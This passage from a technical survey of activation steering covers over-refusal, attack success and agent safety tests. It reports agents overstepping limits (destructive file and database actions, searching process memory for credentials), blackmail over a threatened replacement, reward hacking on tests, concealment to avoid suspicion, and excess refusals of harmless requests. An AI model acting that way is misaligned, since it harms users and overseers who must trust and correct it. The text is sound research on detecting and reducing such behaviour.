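A boost can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests it should answer. In the threshold example, a boost that raised every score by 4 would move the harmless request from −3 to 1, and the model would refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues saw over-refusal when they boosted a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini.

Steering can also cause over-refusal when it isn't meant to affect refusal. Li and colleagues' vector against LGBTQ rights, which points partly along the refusal direction, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. This would look like a safety improvement if only attack success were measured. The self-awareness vector, which points the other way, reduced refusals of harmless requests but made the models more likely to answer harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, it raised attack success from 4% to 42% even without a jailbreak.

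Attack success and false refusals are hard to interpret separately, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. If a boost lowers attack success by 10 points and raises false refusals by 30 points, the model has mainly become less willing to answer. If attack success falls and false refusals stay the same, the boost has made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

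Boosts meant to reduce over-refusal can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The helpfulness vector in *Steering Externalities* had this effect, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* lists Goyal and Daumé's work on over-refusal among the studies in which apparently safe steering weakened a model's safety.

### An audit of preventative steering

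Preventative steering applies the boost only during training, so it cannot disturb the opening of a reply when the model is later used. It can still affect refusal by altering how training changes the weights. Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, and boosted the same trait during training at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested the models on HarmBench, StrongREJECT (a set of harmful requests where a judge scores how helpful the answers are) and the unsafe requests in XSTest, a test of whether models refuse the right requests.

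With hallucination, the boost made the models much safer. The table shows attack success on HarmBench, with the models trained on sycophancy data without a boost for comparison.

| Model | Sycophancy data, no boost | Hallucination data, no boost | Hallucination data, boost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

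The boost was meant to prevent hallucination, but it was much better at protecting refusal. The hallucination score stayed at 70% or more in every model. Most of the improvement in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96%.

The gap between the first two columns suggests that training on the hallucination data badly eroded refusal even without a boost. Much of the boost's effect may have been to prevent this erosion, rather than to make the models safer than they were before training. Tang and colleagues did not report attack success for the original models, so one can't tell how much the training weakened refusal or whether the boosted models ended up more or less safe than the originals. The result doesn't imply that boosting hallucination would make an ordinary model safer.

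They also don't establish why hallucination and refusal should be linked. One possibility is that training on invented answers teaches a model to answer every question, including those it should decline. A model that no longer declines questions it can't answer might also stop refusing harmful requests. The boost would then supply some of this tendency to answer during training, so training would build less of it into the weights.

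If that is right, making a model more truthful need not reduce refusals, since admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests would go together. But the audit doesn't test this for boosts applied during generation. When Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination while the original models generated text, they measured only hallucination and coherence, so an engineer who uses this method would have to test refusal herself.

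In Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose again. On XSTest, Qwen2.5-7B still complied with roughly 25% to 30% of unsafe requests and Qwen2.5-14B with 37% to 43%, though both scored close to zero on the other two tests. The researchers did not use XSTest's harmless requests, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal. However, the models still gave invented answers to most of the hallucination questions, so they were not refusing everything.

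The three tests gave conflicting results for sycophancy. The table shows the change in each test from no boost to a boost of 3, and higher figures mean less safe behavior.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest, unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | not stated | 8.5% to about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% to 14% | 17% to 5% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% to 48% | 67% to 61% | 42% to 59% |

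Every model improved on at least one test and got worse on another. For Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench alone would have shown no change, StrongREJECT alone an improvement, and XSTest alone a 17-point rise in compliance with unsafe requests.

### How much a small difference means

With the boost, Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. This relative increase of 46% is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run, and the audit gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of prompts. All the exact HarmBench percentages it reports match whole numbers of prompts out of 159. If the test had 159 prompts, the model complied with 13 requests without the boost and 19 with it.

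Treating the two sets of replies as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√( (0.082 × 0.918 + 0.119 × 0.881) / 159 ) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +10 points, so the boost may have made Llama less safe, slightly safer or neither. By contrast, the fall from 61.0% to 22.0% with the hallucination vector is more than seven standard errors, far too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

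An engineer can work out in advance how many prompts she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number per condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Reliably detecting a difference between 8.2% and 11.9% takes about 1,030 independent prompts, more than twice as many as in all of HarmBench. With 159 prompts, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size is about 20%.

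She needs fewer prompts if she gives both models the same ones and looks at which replies changed. Prompts that both models refuse, or that both answer, then add no noise. If 3.7% of prompts switched from refusal to compliance and none switched back, about 210 prompts would be enough. If 10% switched in either direction, with the same net change, she would need about 570.

The published percentages don't show how many of Llama's replies changed. An exact paired test gives *p* = 0.03 if six requests switched from refusal to compliance and none switched back, but *p* = 0.07 if seven switched and one switched back. Publishing the result for each prompt would let readers count the changes without rerunning the models.

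Testing on more prompts would not remove all the uncertainty, because fine-tuning is partly random. Two models trained on the same data with the same boost can refuse at different rates, so comparing one model from each condition cannot separate this variation from the effect of the boost. To separate them, the engineer has to train several models in each condition and compare the groups.

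## Effects on what a model does as an agent

A badly chosen boost can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because a user can ignore a chatbot's worse answer, but an agent may delete a file or publish a password before anyone can stop it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview contains some of the most detailed public tests of how boosting affects actions. The researchers steered an earlier version of the model, in which reckless actions were more common, so the results may not carry over to the version Anthropic gave its partners.

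### Restarting real sessions just before the damage

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer. The researchers searched internal sessions for actions that were hard to reverse and that the user had not properly authorised or had explicitly forbidden. Examples include overwriting another developer's work, deleting files without being asked, and changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis.

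The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there. They tested different vectors, adding each one at every token. Starting every run in a situation that had already gone wrong once is more realistic than inventing a scenario and produces more failures to count, but the resulting rates don't show how often the model does damage in ordinary work.

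The model was generally less likely to go ahead if it first reasoned in a thinking block. The researchers then tried many emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features, and found three groups with reliable effects. The card's chart shows the rate of destructive actions with a vector boosted minus the rate with it suppressed. These values aren't in the card's text, but *Section 4b*, an unofficial online summary, gives approximate ones.

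| Vectors | Examples | Effect of boosting on deliberation | Destructive actions, boosted minus suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | about +4% |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | about −5% to −6% |
| Rigour | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | about −5% to −6% |

These differences are modest, and they compare suppression with boosting, so boosting alone would probably produce only about half the effect. The text doesn't give the rate without steering, so a fall of three percentage points could be a small drop in a common behaviour or the loss of most of a rare one.

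The researchers describe no random-vector control for this experiment. But general disruption from steering would not explain why some vectors raised the rate and others lowered it, and subtracting one direction from the other cancels any damage that both cause equally.

### Why a relaxed agent might be more destructive

Surprisingly, boosting peacefulness led to more damage. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative emotion and rigour vectors push it to stop and think. The researchers compare this with people in a bad mood, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act.

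The experiment supports part of this explanation, because each group of vectors moved deliberation and destructive actions in opposite directions. It doesn't show that the change in deliberation caused the change in actions. Boosting paranoia might instead make the model treat the situation as dangerous, which would lead to both more thinking and fewer deletions. Researchers could separate these explanations by requiring or preventing a thinking block during the boost. If the peaceful vector still increased destructive actions when the model had to think first, a lack of deliberation could not be the whole cause.

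The researchers also found that, in sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than in similar sessions where the model's next step was to pause and think. Negative emotion and rigour vectors were less active. According to *Section 4b*, the difference for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five actions before the destructive one. This agrees with the steering results, but because the model paused to think in the comparison sessions, the pattern may be a sign that it is about to act without thinking, whether or not the action is destructive.

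Boosting the "cautious" vector made the model more cautious, so an engineer who wants a safer agent might reasonably consider it. The card doesn't report whether the boosted model finished fewer tasks or interrupted the user more often, so she would have to measure both before deploying it.

### A feature that stops a bad action in two ways

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push the fix to shared code as a digitally signed commit. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign the commit. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of another running program. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off throughout, most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading the memory.

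Anthropic found that boosting the feature strongly reduced the search, although the observation above might suggest that the feature drives it. The share of continuations that kept looking for credentials fell from about 0.9 to nearly zero, according to *Section 4b*, while the share that refused rose to 1. The boosted model typically stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to go on.

Suppressing the same feature also reduced credential searches, but without the refusals. The model didn't consider reading the other program's memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. Counting only credential searches would make both edits look successful, even though boosting stops the agent from working. An evaluation should also record how often the agent refuses and how often it completes the task. Suppression may also weaken monitoring, because Anthropic uses SAE features to flag suspicious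 sessions during training, and a suppressed feature would be less useful for this.

In some other settings, for which the card shows no data, a moderate boost made the bad action more common, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused. The researchers think that such features represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. They suggest that a small boost makes the model more likely to come up with the action and carry it out, while a large one triggers something like guilt, which leads to refusal.

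As evidence, they compared the "unsafe and risky code" feature with their emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, and the three closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine similarity with these three was only 0.13, and similarity alone doesn't show that the emotional part causes the refusals. A more direct test would be to remove that part from the feature's direction and see whether a strong boost still made the model refuse.

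### Why one strength is not enough

An invented example shows how a double role can mislead an engineer. Suppose that a boost changes both the chance that the model comes up with a forbidden action and the chance that it then refuses. The action happens only if the model thinks of it and doesn't refuse:

P(action) = P(idea) × (1 − P(refusal | idea))

| Strength | Comes up with the action | Then refuses | Takes the action |
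|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The engineer will conclude that the boost is dangerous if she tests only a strength of 0.05, and that it works very well if she tests only 0.1. Both results are correct for the strength she tested. But if she finds that 0.1 causes too many refusals and halves it, expecting to keep half the benefit, the agent will take the forbidden action more often than it did with no boost.

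Comparing one boost with one suppression of the same size can still hide an effect. In the example, the rate is 10% at both −0.1 and 0.1, so the difference is zero, even though each edit cuts the rate by 47 percentage points. The card's chart of destructive actions uses this kind of difference, so it could fail to show a vector that reduces those actions whether it is boosted or suppressed. An engineer needs to measure the rate at zero and at several strengths in each direction, and to count refusals separately.

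These curves also depend on the version of the model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A strength chosen for one version may therefore have a different effect in the next.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Five days before the system card, another group at the company published a larger study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. With *a*ₑ for the average activation over the stories about emotion *e*, the vector is

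*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ − (1/171) × Σ *a*

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. They then removed directions that vary a lot in neutral text. One consequence of this formula is that the 171 vectors add up to zero, so boosting calm is exactly the same edit as suppressing the other 170 emotions by the same amount. The experiments therefore can't credit an effect to the presence of calm as opposed to the absence of everything else.

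In the first test, the model plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the second, the model must write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. Passing them by a trick is reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the intended task. The table shows the results for one version of the blackmail scenario and for one coding task, summing a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit.

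| Edit | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, boosted by 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Desperate, suppressed by 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, boosted by 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, suppressed by 0.05 | 66% | 100% |

The strengths are fractions of the activation norm, so these vectors are small compared with many in earlier sections. Across all seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% when desperation was suppressed by 0.1 to about 70% when it was boosted by 0.1. Over the same range for calm, reward hacking fell from about 65% to 10%.

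The blackmail rate didn't always rise or fall steadily with the strength of the boost. With the "angry" vector, it peaked at a boost of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. Suppressing calm by 0.1 often had the same result. The researchers don't count this as blackmail, so the measured rate can fall even when the model does something at least as harmful. In the credential search, by contrast, a strong boost reduced the rate of the bad action because the model refused the task.

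Reading the agent's reasoning would not reliably reveal the boost. When the researchers boosted desperation in the list-summing task, the model cheated by exploiting a regular pattern in the test lists. Its code checked ten entries and used a formula for the rest, but its reasoning sounded composed throughout. When they suppressed calm, the model cheated in a similar way, but its output included words in capitals and a question about whether it was "supposed to CHEAT".

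Boosting the calm vector also made the model more sycophantic in conversation, as did boosting the happy or loving vectors. Suppressing these vectors made it harsher. With no boost, the model politely disagreed with a user who claimed to paint future events. With the loving vector boosted at a strength of 0.1, it suggested that the user might have "extraordinary intuition". An engineer who boosts calm to prevent cheating could therefore get an agent that too readily accepts a user's false beliefs.

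### Whether the two sets of results conflict

In the Mythos Preview experiments, negative emotions made destructive actions less likely, while in Sonnet 4.5 a negative emotion, desperation, made blackmail and cheating more likely. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the system card contains a similar tension. Its chapter on the model's welfare describes desperation rising before reward hacking. For example, when the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, the "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and less active when the model settled for a trivial case.

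The welfare chapter only reports activations, which show that desperation and cheating occurred together in Mythos Preview. The destructive-action experiments instead changed the vectors and measured what happened, so the two sets of results don't establish a contradiction. The evidence that desperation causes cheating comes from a different model, Sonnet 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that boosting either the happy or the sad vector reduced blackmail, which also rules out a simple division into good and bad emotions. Suppressing nervousness increased blackmail, which the model then justified confidently and with few moral doubts. This fits the Mythos Preview results for paranoia, since in both models more worry went with less harm. Desperation has a different effect, perhaps because it is associated with taking extreme measures instead of holding back.

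The two kinds of misconduct also differ in a way that could explain why the same emotion reduces one and not the other, although neither study tests this. More thought would probably help an agent that deletes a colleague's work without checking. In the blackmail test, the model already writes a long passage of reasoning that leads it to make the threat, so more thought may not help at all.

The results for calm are harder to reconcile with those for similar emotions. Boosting "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more destructive, while boosting "calm" made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail or cheat. The difference could come from the model, the task or the exact vector. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same calm, peaceful, desperate and paranoid vectors to one model at several strengths, and measure destructive actions, cheating and blackmail.

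Until someone does this, an engineer has no good reason to assume that a calmer agent is safer. Calm reduced blackmail by 22 percentage points, far more than the 4-point difference in destructive actions for positive emotions. But the sizes of these effects don't show whether calmer agents are safer, because the blackmail scenario was designed to provoke extreme behaviour, while the destructive actions came from real work.

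### Emotions or situations

Peiris offers two explanations for the results. The first, held by Sofroniew and colleagues, is that the vectors represent functional emotions, which are internal patterns that influence the model's behaviour much as emotions influence people, whether or not the model feels anything. The second is that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly overlap with the model's representations of them.

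On the second view, "desperate" is a rough stand-in for "an agent running out of options". That would explain why the signal falls when the model finds a way out, even a dishonest one. In the failed proof, activation of the hope and satisfaction vectors rose as the model presented its final answer, which was wrong. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing, but natural for a representation of finishing a task. But people also feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right, so the rise isn't that odd for an emotion.

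Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, boosting it should make the model sound desperate. This doesn't follow, because an internal state can affect a choice without affecting the tone. Elsewhere Peiris writes that boosting desperation changed the tone of the output "but not the behavioural outcome". In the published results, however, the model cheated far more often, and its tone in the coding example hardly changed.

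Peiris objects that the emotional explanation is hard to disprove, because one can always name a different emotion for each kind of misconduct. The same objection applies to the situational explanation, since one can just as easily name a different situation for each kind.

Peiris proposes ways to test the two views. The system card describes two sessions in which the model concealed what it had done. In one, it came across an answer it had been told not to look at, used it, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports SAE features related to manipulation for these sessions but no emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat while those features were strongly active, the vectors would fail to capture something important about concealment.

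Such a result would matter most for monitoring, because it would show that a system that monitors for desperation or anger can miss calm, strategic deception. It would not show that emotion vectors have no causal role in other kinds of misconduct. Peiris also suggests checking whether SAE features for reward hacking become active before desperation does. Timing alone can't establish the cause, so the researchers would also have to suppress the reward-hacking features and desperation separately and see whether the cheating stopped.

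The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused the company of anthropomorphism. Anthropic had anticipated this objection, writing that "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with effects on behaviour, and that the vectors aren't evidence of subjective experience. For someone who wants to boost a vector, it matters more how far its effects extend. If the vector only stands in for a situation, it may stop working wherever the situation and the emotional language don't occur together, so she should test it on every kind of task the agent will do.

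### Agents that recognise a test

Testing an agent is harder when it can tell that the situation is artificial. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail experiments because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. A boost could therefore make an agent seem safer by making it more likely to suspect a test.

Anthropic researchers looked for test awareness in Mythos Preview using a tool that turns activations into short descriptions. They found signs of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated safety tests, and signs of unspoken awareness in only about 0.3% of turns in real Claude Code sessions. When they suppressed three vectors related to being tested or watched, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation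 changed little. An engineer can check a boost the same way, by measuring its effect with and without test awareness suppressed.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of its activations indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The card also reports that steering against awareness of being graded affected how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Its table of contents lists no new steering experiment on destructive actions, so the April results remain the main evidence on how steering affects them.

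The first version of the June card also described a plan to use steering in the public product. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company intended to use methods such as steering vectors to make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models, without telling the user. After strong criticism, it replaced this plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model. Under the original plan, a programmer whose agent wrote poor code could not have told whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or the company had steered it.

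## Reducing the side effects, and choosing between boosting and other methods

If a boost has unacceptable side effects, an engineer can look for a vector with fewer of them, apply the vector to fewer inputs, or use a prompt or fine-tuning instead. Each option has drawbacks, and the scores that researchers usually report don't measure some of them.

### Choosing a vector by the text it produces

Boosting an SAE feature can make a model write something other than what the feature fires on. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Boosting it made the model write the digits of years, presumably because a year often follows the month. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, therefore starts from the desired effect on the text and looks for a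 steering vector that produces it.

To measure a vector's effect, they add it at layer 12 while the model writes many short completions. They then feed the finished text back through the model, average the values of 16,384 SAE features, and subtract the averages for text written without a boost. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear map that predicts the changes *y* from the steering vector *x*:

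*y* ≈ *xM* + *b*

Each column of the matrix *M* belongs to one SAE feature, and *b* is the change that occurs whatever the vector. To raise feature *j*, they use

*s* = *Mⱼ*/‖*Mⱼ*‖ − *Mb*/‖*Mb*‖

rescaled to length 1. Subtracting the *b* term is meant to counteract the general damage that any boost does to the text. Used alone, this term raised coherence scores, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which may have misled the judge.

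The formula does not force the other features to stay the same. Trying to hold them fixed, by using the pseudoinverse of *M* to solve for a vector that moves only feature *j*, worked much worse, with an average score of 0.12 compared with 0.36. Chalnev and colleagues explain that they had set each training vector's strength so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. A disruptive vector reaches that limit at a low strength, so its effects look small in the data, and the map therefore already favours directions that do little damage.

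The method needs a suitable SAE feature and a separate round of measurements for each layer. It was tested on pretrained models that wrote about topics such as weddings and London, so it is unclear how well it would work for boosting caution in a chatbot.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, extend the method to concepts that are spread over several features. They run examples with and without the desired behaviour through the autoencoder and subtract the average feature values. They discard features that fire on more than 1% of tokens, since these would dominate the result, and features that fire mainly on the marker at the start of a text. The largest remaining differences form a target list *t*, which replaces the single feature in the earlier formula:

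*v* = *Mt*/‖*Mt*‖ − *Mb*/‖*Mb*‖

They compared four methods on nine topics. The score multiplies a judge's ratings for behaviour and coherence, each between 0 and 1.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The newest method won on eight topics in the smaller model but only four in the larger one, where mean-difference vectors won on three.

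A cleaner vector did not allow a much stronger boost. With all four methods, MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal up to a strength of about 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150. Chalnev and colleagues got their best results for the London topic at a strength of 100, using the same model and layer and vectors of the same length. The model may therefore lose much of its accuracy at the setting a judge rates best for behaviour and coherence. Soo and colleagues ran MMLU with vectors for three other topics, so nobody has confirmed this for London.

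### Choosing features by whether the model succeeds

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, start from a task instead of a concept. They have the model answer up to 4,000 questions, record how strongly each SAE feature fires while the model writes, and correlate this with whether the answer is right. They boost the best-correlated feature in each layer by its average value on correct answers. A stricter version keeps only the features that improve results on validation questions. The process takes about nine minutes on one graphics card.

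On Gemma 2 2B, boosting raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, almost as much as fine-tuning did (55.8%). It also broke far fewer answers that had been right. Cho and colleagues measure this with the side effect ratio:

side effect ratio = answers that became wrong / all answers that changed for better or worse

Boosting corrected 697 answers and broke 182, for a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and broke 1,108, for a ratio of 0.41. The net gains are almost identical, but fine-tuning introduced about six times as many new mistakes. The ratio covers only the task for which the researchers chose the features, so it doesn't measure changes in other behaviours.

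Part of the MMLU gain may come from answering in the expected format. The unboosted model scored 55.4% when forced to answer with one of the four letters, compared with 56.3% for the boosted model in the same run. However, the boost kept 89% of its average gain when the researchers left out features for punctuation and formatting.

On BBQ social bias questions that don't give enough information to single anyone out, the stricter version raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.0% without making any correct answers wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found a feature labeled as relating to neutrality and balance, much like the features that reduced bias in Anthropic's 2024 study.

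Refusal caused more problems. The table shows one run in which Cho and colleagues varied the strength of a boost meant to make the model refuse harmful requests.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

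The paper recommends a boosting strength of 1 and calls the gain a targeted safety improvement. But at that strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by 19.5 percentage points and refusals of harmful ones by only 14, so the main effect was that the model refused more often in general. MMLU accuracy barely changed. At a strength of 2, refusals of harmless requests fell again because the model had stopped working properly.

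On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, average accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points across runs. With the stricter version, it fell by only about one point. The researchers suggest that a fixed boost works poorly for multi-step reasoning because each step needs something different.

Newer work still selects features by how they behave on data. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares how often each feature fires on harmful and on harmless replies. Only four of the ten features it examined fired strongly on safety-related text, so a search by label would probably have missed the other six.

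### Boosting only when a detector fires

Even a clean vector changes the model's activations on inputs that need no correction. Conditional boosting avoids most of this by adding the vector only when a detector finds a chosen condition, such as a harmful request. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the detector uses a second vector that represents the condition. The program compares this vector with the activation at one layer and applies the boost if the similarity is above a threshold, or below it, depending on the setting. Results depend heavily on the layer, the threshold, and this setting.

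Other designs replace the on-off switch. *GAPS* (2026) describes one that scales the boost with the detector's output. Its own method makes a separate decision for each number in the activation at each step. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) first uses a classifier to decide whether a request is about shutting the model down. It then tries up to five strengths and picks the smallest that changes the response enough, so the strength can vary between inputs. However, the test model was very small.

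A detector's errors matter most when few inputs need the boost. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs need it, and that the detector catches 95% of those and fires by mistake on 2% of the rest. It correctly boosts 95 inputs and wrongly boosts 198, so about two thirds of the boosted inputs (198 of 293) did not need it. In general, with *p* for the share of inputs that need the boost, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the unneeded share is

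*f*(1 − *p*) / [ *f*(1 − *p*) + *dp* ]

| Inputs that need the boost | Correct boosts per 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Boosts not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 95% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 16% |

Testing the detector on equal numbers of both kinds of input would show only 2% of boosts wasted. Estimating the share wasted in actual use requires measuring false alarms on ordinary traffic.

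Conditional boosting can still be worthwhile even when most of the boosts it applies are unnecessary. The strongest refusal boost in Phi-3 Mini raised refusals of harmless requests by 62 percentage points. Applied to all 9,900 harmless inputs in the example, it would cause about 6,100 extra false refusals. With the detector, it would cause about 120, or somewhat more if the false alarms fall on requests the model was already close to refusing. However, the detector would miss five of the 100 inputs that need the boost, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

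False alarms add up when a detector runs repeatedly. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, an agent that takes 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one unneeded boost. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, so the engineer should count them per task as well as per step.

Even a detector that recognises the right moments may not help. *VERS* steers a model to reduce doubt and so shorten its reasoning, but this sometimes also removes useful checks. To protect those checks, the researchers paused the steering whenever a probe detected that one might be starting. Accuracy was 86.75% with the probe and 87.75% with pauses at random places. The gap is small, but there is no sign that the probe helped. Random pausing is a good control for any conditional boost because it shows whether the timing matters or the model simply benefits from less steering.

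### Comparison with prompting

Prompting is the obvious alternative to boosting, since anyone can write a prompt and it needs no access to the model's activations. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for setting a model's output language. They asked three models to translate English sentences and either named the target language in the prompt or boosted an SAE feature for it.

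In Zwirner and colleagues' results, boosting produced the right language 92% of the time on average, and prompting about 97%. Translation quality differed much more. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the boosted models averaged about 12 and the prompted ones about 32. The researchers explain that the boosted models mostly translated correctly but then continued with meaningless text. The comparison favours boosting, because they reported the best-performing feature for each language on this task.

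Boosting did better when Llama 3.1 8B had to answer English questions in another language.

| Target language | Prompt: right language | Boost: right language | Both: right language | Both: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% | 38% | 84% | 60% |
| Spanish | 29% | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| Chinese | 20% | 82% | 96% | 55% |

Neither method alone gave more than 46% correct answers in any language. But these models had no training in following instructions, which put prompting at a disadvantage. A chatbot told to answer in Spanish would probably do this much more reliably.

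*Steer Like the LLM* tries to make boosting behave more like prompting. Comparing activations with and without an instruction showed that a prompt changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary boost adds the same vector everywhere. The researchers therefore calculate a strength for each token:

*h* ← *h* + *α* × max(0, *w*·*h* + *c*) × *v*

One version trains *w*, *c* and *v* at every layer so that the boosted activations match those of a successfully prompted model. When outputs were kept as coherent as those from prompting, this version produced stronger evil, sycophancy and hallucination than prompting did in all three models tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it scored 83.9 out of 100, compared with 71.6 for prompting and 34.8 for a mean-difference vector at one layer. Trained vectors with a fixed strength at every layer scored 83.6, so varying the strength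 between tokens made little difference in that model.

Boosting alone did not consistently beat prompting at getting models to follow formatting instructions, but combining the two worked well. Accuracy with a prompt alone was between 62% and 86%, depending on the model, and adding a boost at one layer raised it to between 83% and 93%. Coherence fell by up to 6 points.

Yang and colleagues tested the same method for a wider range of side effects, including changes in maths, social bias and refusal. No activation steering method expressed the chosen concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. This table shows some of their English results for Gemma 2 2B, with each measure scored from 0 to 2.

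| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Trained boost from *Steer Like the LLM* | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The trained boost produced the strongest expression of the concept but reduced relevance more than four times as much as the better prompt did. The mean-difference vector, which most engineers would try first, did worse than that prompt on all three measures. However, the 500 concepts were taken from SAE labels and may not represent faults such as recklessness.

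An engineer should therefore start with a carefully written prompt. If the prompt works only some of the time, she can keep it and add a weak boost. Boosting alone makes more sense when the model follows instructions poorly or when she needs finer control over the strength of the effect than a prompt allows.

### Comparison with fine-tuning, and what survives it

Fine-tuning suits faults that a model can correct only by learning something new. Cho and colleagues' boost left accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, at about 3.8%, which suggests that it strengthened existing abilities without adding knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fine-tuning scored 35.3% and the boost 30.9%. A boost is easier to adjust or remove, so it suits a fault that appears only in some tasks.

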